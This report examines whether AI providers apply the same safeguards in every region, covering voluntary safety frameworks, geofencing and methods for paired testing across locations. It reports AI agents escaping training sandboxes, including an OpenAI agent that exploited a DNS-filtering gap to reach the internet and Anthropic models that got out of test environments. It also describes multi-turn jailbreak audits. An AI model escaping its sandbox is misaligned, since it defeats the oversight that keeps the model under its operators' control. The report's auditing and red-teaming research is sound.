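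A second model still creates work that this sum leaves out. The company has to guard two sets of weights, and when researchers find a flaw in one version, they have to check the other. Having separate regional versions also makes little sense for safeguards against catastrophic misuse. A regional model seems most plausible for matters of local law and taste, such as what a chatbot may say about a religion or an election.

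### A test that only the EU requires

Now suppose only the EU requires a test before a model goes on sale. The provider sells the same model everywhere, so it runs the test once. Its response to the result can still differ by region. If the model gives too much help with cyberattacks, the provider can retrain it for everyone or put a filter on European accounts.

The timing can differ too. If the test takes six weeks, the provider could start selling to Americans at once and make Europeans wait. Americans would then be using the model before anyone knew the result.

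Voluntary commitments partly close this gap. Google DeepMind has promised to assess a new frontier model before first releasing it to anyone outside Google, in any country, except for low-risk releases such as those to a small group of trusted testers. Google would therefore break its own policy if it launched a new frontier model to the American public first and tested it later for Europe.

OpenAI has made one related promise that does depend on the region. It will reassess a model and update its risk report if it has reason to think the model's risks are no longer acceptable for the reasons it gave, but it promises this only for models subject to the EU AI Act. This limit matters little while OpenAI sells the same models in Europe and the United States, because a reassessment done for the EU also covers the models Americans use. The promise would not cover a model that OpenAI kept out of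 Europe.

### Models that only employees use

Before a provider sells a model, its own staff may use it to write code or run experiments. Nobody outside the company has access yet, so there are no customers to separate by location. A government can regulate this internal use if the company has its offices or computers there. California, for example, requires summaries of the risks from internal use. A country that only buys the finished product has much less leverage at this stage, though it can threaten to block the product later.

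The companies' own policies cover internal models unevenly:

- In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises public risk reports on all its publicly deployed models. It includes an internal model if the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. Any model that does large-scale research without human involvement counts.
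- Google DeepMind reviews "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to automate AI research, for signs that the model might undermine human control. For weapons and cyberattacks, it requires a review only before external release. It thinks background checks and access restrictions deal with the risk from its own staff.
- OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to internal models only "in some cases", when the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Its older policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), goes further. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

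For a person in a country without a frontier AI law, these policies are almost the only protection against an accident inside a laboratory in California. That protection doesn't depend on where the person lives, because the policies apply before the model has any customers.

### What the companies have promised, and to whom

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the broadest commitment, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More had joined by February 2025. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

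The signatories said nothing about treating users in different countries alike. The text refers to geography mainly when it mentions their home governments, which may advise on the thresholds and may receive details that a company doesn't publish. But although a company can withhold a model from Korea and deploy it elsewhere, a commitment to "not develop" a model can't have a regional exception, because there would be no model to deploy anywhere.

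Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since put the details in their own frameworks. OpenAI reaffirmed the Seoul promises in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which begins with the company's *Preparedness Framework*. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written when Anthropic's policy was still at version 2.2, the evaluation organisation METR counted 12 developers with such policies.

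None of the three companies promises the same treatment everywhere in so many words. They make promises about models and risks, and the user's country isn't among the reasons they give for weaker protection. The reasons they do give mostly concern competitors and the kind of release:

- Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It also lets some trusted users bypass its classifiers.
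- Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do. If a rival model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may judge that its own release adds little risk. It also considers how widely it will release the model and, where relevant, the benefits of publishing the weights.
- OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

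Google DeepMind considers how widely it releases a model, which could indirectly make its safeguards depend on location. It says, for example, that a small, private deployment may pose much less risk than a large, public one. A company could similarly argue that a launch in a single small country needs fewer safeguards because it is also limited. This argument would be poor for risks involving weapons or cyberattacks, because one user with bad intentions is enough to cause harm.

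The companies' aims also make regional exceptions hard to justify. Under its policy, Anthropic expects to keep its products from making individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If it switched off its biological-weapons classifiers in one country, people there could use its products to cause one. The policy doesn't explicitly require equal treatment across countries, but Anthropic would find it difficult to follow the policy with the classifiers off in a whole country.

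This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary harms. The frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and, in some cases, large-scale manipulation. They leave out notices, privacy, sexual images and most protections for children, which providers can most easily vary by region. A provider can keep every promise in its framework and still give teenagers in Texas a different product from teenagers in Australia.

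### Can a worldwide promise survive regional rules?

The pessimistic argument is that if companies often confine a costly rule to the place that enforces it, a voluntary worldwide commitment seems unlikely to last, because it also costs money and nobody enforces it. On this view, we should expect providers to do what the law requires in each region and gradually stop keeping their worldwide commitments.

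Some companies have behaved this way, as Airbnb did with the right to erasure and Facebook with facial recognition.

The reply is that a worldwide minimum is compatible with regional additions. Let m be the level of protection a company has promised everyone, and let l be the level that the law requires in a given region. A company that keeps its promise and obeys the law provides

max(m, l)

in each region, meaning whichever is higher. If Anthropic runs its biological-weapons classifiers worldwide and adds a 14-day cancellation right in Germany, Germans get more than Americans and Anthropic has broken no promise. It breaks one only if some region gets less than m. A regional difference is therefore no evidence of a broken commitment until someone has checked what the commitment was.

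Two of the companies have organised their policies along these lines. Anthropic limits its policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and writes a separate document where a law requires something more or different. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May and described it as an account of how the company meets Californian and European law. The *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law.

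OpenAI assigns the legal duties to different companies. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the EU code, with its own board overseeing the risks. But OpenAI wrote one text for both jurisdictions, and this has caused some spillover. The EU code requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. Manipulation isn't part of California's definition of catastrophic risk or one of the three categories that OpenAI tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*, but it is in the document that OpenAI publishes to comply with Californian law. The practical effect is small so far. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and hasn't defined any risk levels for it.

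Local laws sometimes get in the way of a safeguard, and the formula doesn't account for this because it assumes they can only add protection. For example, while Europeans waited for ChatGPT's age prediction, they had less protection than OpenAI intended for everyone.

A company can also lower m. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, explaining that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of all its competitors, and it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

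Anthropic dropped the stronger promise everywhere at once, in the EU as well as in Kenya. Its stated reason was competition, and differences between countries' rules played little part. Judging by this case, competition threatens worldwide safety commitments more than geofencing does.

New laws could raise or lower m. According to GovAI, the rules in California, New York and the EU built on companies' own frameworks. Where such a law exists, a company can no longer freely drop the promises it covers. The company could still drop the parts that no law requires, arguing that regulators are now handling the matter. Because people in countries without such laws have only m, they would lose the most.

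### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got onto the public internet during a training run in which it was supposed to practise searches on a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. It then reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

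OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. This was the company's second halt in three months, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. This pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

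OpenAI could not have paused training only for Europe. A model in training has no European users or European version, and stopping its training may delay the next model for everyone. OpenAI could have stopped the computers in one country and continued in another, but that would only have moved the work. This also limits what a national ban on training could achieve, because a company might respond by training abroad.

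The pause shows only that some safety decisions apply to everyone once a company has made them, not that companies will make them. No regional law ordered it, so it isn't an example of a strict rule spreading. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The AI Office can restrict or recall a model that is on the European market, but this one wasn't on any market.

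The pause also did not bind OpenAI's rivals. After OpenAI's earlier halt, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of a test environment. 北京商报 reports that it then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

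Regulators could still make a training safeguard a condition of selling the finished model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) says structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If the EU made this a condition of entering its market, a provider would have to document the whole run or keep the model out of the EU, because a training run has no separate European part.

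ChatGPT and OpenAI's public API kept working throughout the September pause. A user in Paris or Ohio who compared the product before and during the pause would have found no difference.

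## How an outsider could check whether a provider treats regions alike

Providers rarely publish which safeguards run in which countries, so an outsider has to test for differences. The natural method is a paired test, in which the outsider sends the same request from two places at the same time and compares the answers.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the same companies' programming interfaces (APIs) by sending identical prompts to both. Most of the same procedure can be used to compare two locations, such as Paris and Ohio.

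### A paired test, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot refuses requests for abusive jokes about religions more often in France, which restricts hate speech, than in Ohio.

1. Write the prompts, say 200 different ones, and decide what counts as a refusal before sending any. Add some harmless prompts to catch a filter that blocks too much. Everything is in English and goes to both places word for word.
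2. Open several accounts for each place, with the same subscription, stated age and settings. Switch off memory and web search where the product allows it.
3. Change the vantage point and nothing else. In a full test, the IP address, account country, payment card and phone number all move together, while the browser's language stays the same.
4. Send each prompt from both places within seconds. Wang and colleagues' software makes every session wait until all of them have a fresh chat open and the prompt ready, then submits them together.
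5. Repeat the whole set on other days, rotating the accounts.
6. Remove the location labels, shuffle the answers and give them to someone who doesn't know where each one came from.

It also helps to send an extra set from a second address in Ohio. Location can't explain a gap between the two Ohio sets, so that gap shows how much difference comes from chance and other factors.

Blind scoring is difficult because responses can reveal what is meant to be hidden. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) classified responses without identifying the model that wrote them, but the text often revealed the nationality in the prompt. Similarly, a scorer can tell where an answer came from if it lists a French helpline. The tester can mask such details before scoring and record them separately, since most people would want a local helpline.

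If there are thousands of answers, a model can score them while people check a sample. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had two people check the sample without knowing which model had written each answer or whether it came from an app or an API.

The work is slow but feasible. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in any three-hour window to avoid burdening the companies or setting off bot detection. At that rate, 200 prompts take about four hours and 1,500 take about 30 hours. They also warn that a platform's terms may restrict automated browsing, even for research.

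### What else can make two answers differ

| Nuisance | How it misleads | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The same prompt gets a refusal once and an answer the next time | Compare rates over many prompts and repeat the set |
| Silent model updates | Paris gets Tuesday's model and Ohio gets Monday's | Send both requests together |
| Product experiments | The company is trying a new filter on one of the accounts | Use several accounts in each place and note which model the product reports |
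| Stored memory | An earlier prompt affects a later answer | Switch memory off, open new chats and randomise the order |
| Conflicting location signals | The account is American but the address is French | Move every signal together, then one at a time |

Unannounced updates are common enough to affect a comparison between regions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 29 API endpoints from seven providers. All but three affected models with published weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested one OpenAI endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. If a tester runs queries from Paris in March and from Ohio in May, any difference may therefore be due to updates made in between rather than to location.

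Product experiments and ordinary routing can look like geofencing. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that ChatGPT's website served a free account the small GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the rest, sometimes switching mid-conversation. Gemini's website also alternated between two models. A tester with only one account in each city could easily mistake this switching for a regional difference.

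Memory complicates the comparison because it can differ by region. Steel and colleagues note that Canadians on Meta AI get the same memory and personalisation as Americans, while Europeans get a restricted version. Switching memory off makes the comparison cleaner but hides that difference. Some products don't let users switch it off, and phone verification makes it impractical to open a new account for every conversation. A tester could run the main test with memory off and a smaller one with each region's default settings.

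To find out which location signal a provider uses, the tester needs to try a French account and an American account, each from both Paris and Ohio. If the answers differ by account, the provider is relying on the account's country. If they differ by where the tester connects, it is relying on the IP address.

### What went wrong in the web studies

Researchers who measure websites have already made, or narrowly avoided, most of the mistakes available here.

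A VPN server may not be where its seller says it is. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido, 2026) checked 221 addresses from four VPN companies. Twenty-four failed a lookup in a location database, and another 24 responded too slowly to a probe in the city where they were supposed to be, so more than a fifth were unusable. In *ICLab* (2019), a project that measures internet censorship used VPN services that advertised servers in 216 countries, but its deliberately cautious check could confirm only 55.

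For geofencing, a server's location in the provider's database can matter more than its true location. If a server is in Virginia but the database puts it in Norway, the user probably gets the Norwegian version. Outsiders don't know which database a provider uses, so it is safest to discard any address that fails a check of either its true location or its database location. Singh and colleagues also found that two VPN companies in the same country could lead to different servers for the same website, so a tester should use more than one company. Volunteers living in each country would be better than VPNs because their accounts and connections are real.

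Automatic detectors also miss some cookie notices. Van Eijk and colleagues' detector missed about 18% of them, and the crawler in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), which worked from archived pages, caught only 53% of the banners that people found by hand.

A refusal detector that misses the same share of refusals in both places will understate any real gap between them, while one that misses a larger share in one place can show a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of requests in both France and Ohio, but the French refusals use unfamiliar wording and the detector misses 18% of them. France's measured refusal rate would then be about 74%.

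False alarms can also cluster on one topic. *Refusal Is Not Scored* used a filter that looked for stock refusal phrases, and 63 of the 67 responses it flagged were real refusals. The other four were all substantive answers about North Korea that happened to contain such a phrase.

A comparison can also lose cases when sites block visitors by location. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) tried to capture 2,579 websites and got 2,490 from Paris and 2,492 from New York. The totals are nearly equal, but the missing sites weren't all the same ones because some sites blocked visitors by location. Keeping only the sites that load everywhere, as Rasaii and colleagues did, makes the comparison fair but hides the blocking.

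Steel and colleagues found that Meta AI sometimes stopped a conversation and locked the account for 24 hours. If that happened more often in one region and testers discarded those sessions as technical failures, the stricter region would look more permissive than it is. Testers therefore need to label each attempt as answered, refused, blocked or unavailable.

Some websites also recognise automated visitors and treat them differently, as *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023) points out. An outsider can easily check for this by typing a few dozen of the prompts by hand.

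### How many prompts are enough

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true refusal rates in the two places. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The number of independent requests they need in each place is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. For refusal rates of 90% and 80%, this gives

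7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196

For 97% and 95%, it gives

7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500

Small gaps require large samples to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. They can still matter a great deal. If the refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 97% to 95%, the share that get through rises from 3% to 5%.

"Independent" is the demanding word here. It is tempting to write 20 prompts and send each of them ten times, which also gives 200 answers. But a chatbot that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so the ninth repeat adds very little. If each prompt goes out m times, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, then n answers are worth only

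n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests of web interfaces, two runs of the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, about 95% of the time. If refusals were equally consistent at a 90% refusal rate, ρ would be about 0.71, and the 200 answers would be worth about 27. Repeats do show how erratic the chatbot is, but they can't replace new prompts. Slight rewordings of one prompt have the same weakness.

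Using the same prompts in both places can reduce the number needed, because a prompt that everyone refuses affects both equally. If a French filter adds refusals for 10% of prompts and nothing else varies, McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome differs between the places, needs about 76 pairs instead of 196. Chatbots' answers also vary at random, which raises the number back towards 200, so 196 different prompts is a sensible target.

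Other things push it higher:

- With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, a tester should expect one false alarm on average. Dividing the threshold by 20, a standard correction, raises the requirement from 196 to about 370.
- A scorer who misses 18% of refusals everywhere turns 90% and 80% into 74% and 66%. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 490 prompts in each place.

### Why the app and the API need separate tests

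Most researchers test a provider's API, which is much easier to test than its app. But regional notices, age checks and filters are likely to be in the app, where a chatbot can behave quite differently.

Steel and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal tested four chatbots in May and June 2026 against six kinds of harm named in a Canadian online safety bill, including violence, child self-harm and non-consensual intimate images. They set ten harmful goals, each in English and French. Another AI model played a determined user, opening with a harmless question and escalating over up to 20 turns. A separate model scored the replies, and an attack counted as successful if the chatbot complied in full.

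| Chatbot | Successful attacks through the API | Successful attacks through the website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API at the time | 5% |

Each figure covers 60 attacks, and 145 of the 420 attacks succeeded overall. Someone who tested only the APIs would have concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini were equally easy to misuse, but on the websites, attacks on ChatGPT failed far more often than attacks on Gemini.

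The reason for ChatGPT's gap is unclear. The website mostly served GPT-5.3-mini, while the API tests used GPT-5.3-chat, so either the website's safeguards or its model could explain the difference. The 60 attacks were three attempts at each of 20 combinations of goal and language, so they carry less information than attacks on 60 separate goals would. In 27% of the combinations of chatbot, language, goal and access route, one attempt succeeded and another failed. The attacking model caused some of this variation by writing new prompts each time.

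The table doesn't show that Meta AI got its low figure with a filter that blocked 87% of the conversations outright, usually in response to the harmless opening question.

A tester also can't measure the API and apply a standard correction, because the gap between app and API changes direction. Klem and Peters found that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was generally more common in the apps, but DeepSeek sided with both parties to the same dispute in 43% of cases in its app and 82.3% through its API. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in conversations with simulated users who showed signs of delusion, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API.

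The gap can also appear suddenly. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in November 2025, one Grok model scored a pseudo-scientific claim at 75 through the API and 72 through the website. In a later round, the model still scored it at 75 through the API but mostly at zero through the website.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the APIs by adding hidden instructions that had leaked or circulated publicly. The average accuracy gap between app and API fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. An outsider who wants to know what an app gives people in Paris therefore has to test the app itself.

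Testing both the app and the API also helps to locate the source of a regional difference. If responses in Paris and Ohio differ in the app but not through the API, the product layer is probably the cause. If they differ in both, the provider may be serving different models or filtering its API by region as well.

### Do both places get the same model?

Statisticians have developed tests that can help check whether a provider treats regions alike. Most are designed to catch companies that sell access to one model and quietly serve a cheaper one, but some can compare what a provider serves in two regions.

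Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start from the fact that a model's answers vary at random but follow a pattern. The tester collects many answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia, and lines up pairs of answers to count the positions at which they have the same character. If one model wrote everything, a Paris answer should match an Ohio answer about as often as it matches another Paris answer. The test statistic is

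D = (average match within Paris) + (average match within Ohio) − 2 × (average match between Paris and Ohio)

and it should be close to zero if the model is the same. To see how large D can get by chance, the tester shuffles the Paris and Ohio labels many times and recalculates it.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this kind of test detected changes such as compressing the model's weights or adding a hidden watermark to its text with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A regional comparison doesn't need published weights, because answers collected in Ohio can serve as the reference for answers collected in Paris. The method could therefore work on closed models such as Claude and GPT.

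*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an alternative for models whose weights are public. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, according to *DiFR* (2025). The tester then ranks all the answers by the scores the trusted copy gives them. If the API serves the same model, its answer should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The prompts should look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the test and switch to the right model.

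Both methods don't work well when providers differ for legitimate reasons, such as serving the same model with different randomness settings or default instructions. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies adjusted versions of both tests to tolerate such differences. When it then simulated a provider that swapped in another model for 10% of 200 requests, neither test ever detected the swap.

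TokenRhythm's method first corrects for anything that shifts all the answers together, then counts the answers that still look unusual for the model the provider claims to use. It caught the 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of honest providers. But in one setting that imitated ordinary use, it never detected an older version of the same model, even with 400 requests. It also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check ChatGPT or Claude.

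An identity test can't replace comparing refusals. If the product tells the model that the user is in Germany, the wording of its answers may change enough to fail the test even though the weights are the same. And a regional filter on sexual images wouldn't change a paragraph about a bank, so two regions could pass the test and still have different safeguards.

### Which claims can an outsider check?

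| Claim | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses the same requests everywhere | Anyone with time and several accounts | Paired test |
| Everyone sees the notice that it is an AI | Anyone | Screenshots from each place |
| Users everywhere get the same terms | Anyone | Reading the regional versions |
| Teenagers get the same protection everywhere | Researchers, with difficulty | Test accounts or teenage volunteers |
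| The company tested the model properly before release | Regulators, or auditors with access | Test records and the model itself |
| The weights are equally secure everywhere | Regulators, or auditors with access | Inspecting systems and staff procedures |
| Models used only by employees have safeguards | Regulators, or auditors with access | Internal logs and interviews |

Terms are easy to compare, but they only show what a company has promised. An outsider can read that conversations from a certain country are not used for training, but has no practical way to confirm it.

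Age checks are difficult to test from outside because companies increasingly guess a user's age from behaviour. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four chatbots verified age at sign-up, and none of the companies published error rates for their guesses. A tester who opens a new account and claims to be 13 may not behave enough like a 13-year-old to trigger the same response, and lying about age usually breaks the terms of service. Age checks also differ because of local law. In Italy, for example, ChatGPT users lose features if they don't verify their age within 60 days of being prompted by OpenAI. Anthropic checks ages proactively in some US states where the law requires app stores to verify users' ages.

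An outsider cannot directly check a company's release tests, the security of its model weights or its internal use of its models. They can only read what the company has published about these and check whether it is consistent.

The EU's AI Office can evaluate models when the documents it has received aren't enough, or when it is investigating large-scale risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. But its job is to enforce EU law, so it has no particular reason to check whether Americans get the same safeguards.

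Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status, which requires a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests and a plan to protect the data. The regulator can then require a very large platform or search engine to give them data for research on systemic risks in the EU. Article 40(12) separately covers data that is publicly accessible on the service. These duties begin for ChatGPT in January.

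This could help answer questions that paired tests can't, such as how often a filter blocks real users in France. But the law concerns risks in the EU, so researchers may get the French records without the American ones they need for a comparison. The law also gives them access to data, but no right to inspect weights or watch a safety test. Wang and colleagues point to earlier audits of social media, which found that the data a platform supplies may not match what its users see. Even researchers with official access would therefore have reason to run their own tests.

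### Finding a difference and failing to find one

If a careful test finds a gap, and finds it again on another day with other accounts, the provider's service treats those prompts differently in the two places. One such result disproves a claim that everyone gets the same safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a law, a commercial choice or a mistake caused the gap.

Finding no gap is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of 196 prompts in both Paris and Ohio. The true rates could still differ by about six percentage points in either direction, using the usual 95% confidence interval. To support a claim of equal treatment, the tester has to decide in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger. With refusal rates around 95% and a tolerance of two points, that takes about 2,000 independent prompts in each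 place. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of request tested, and only at the time of the test. Requests for abusive jokes, for example, can't reveal a filter on election questions.
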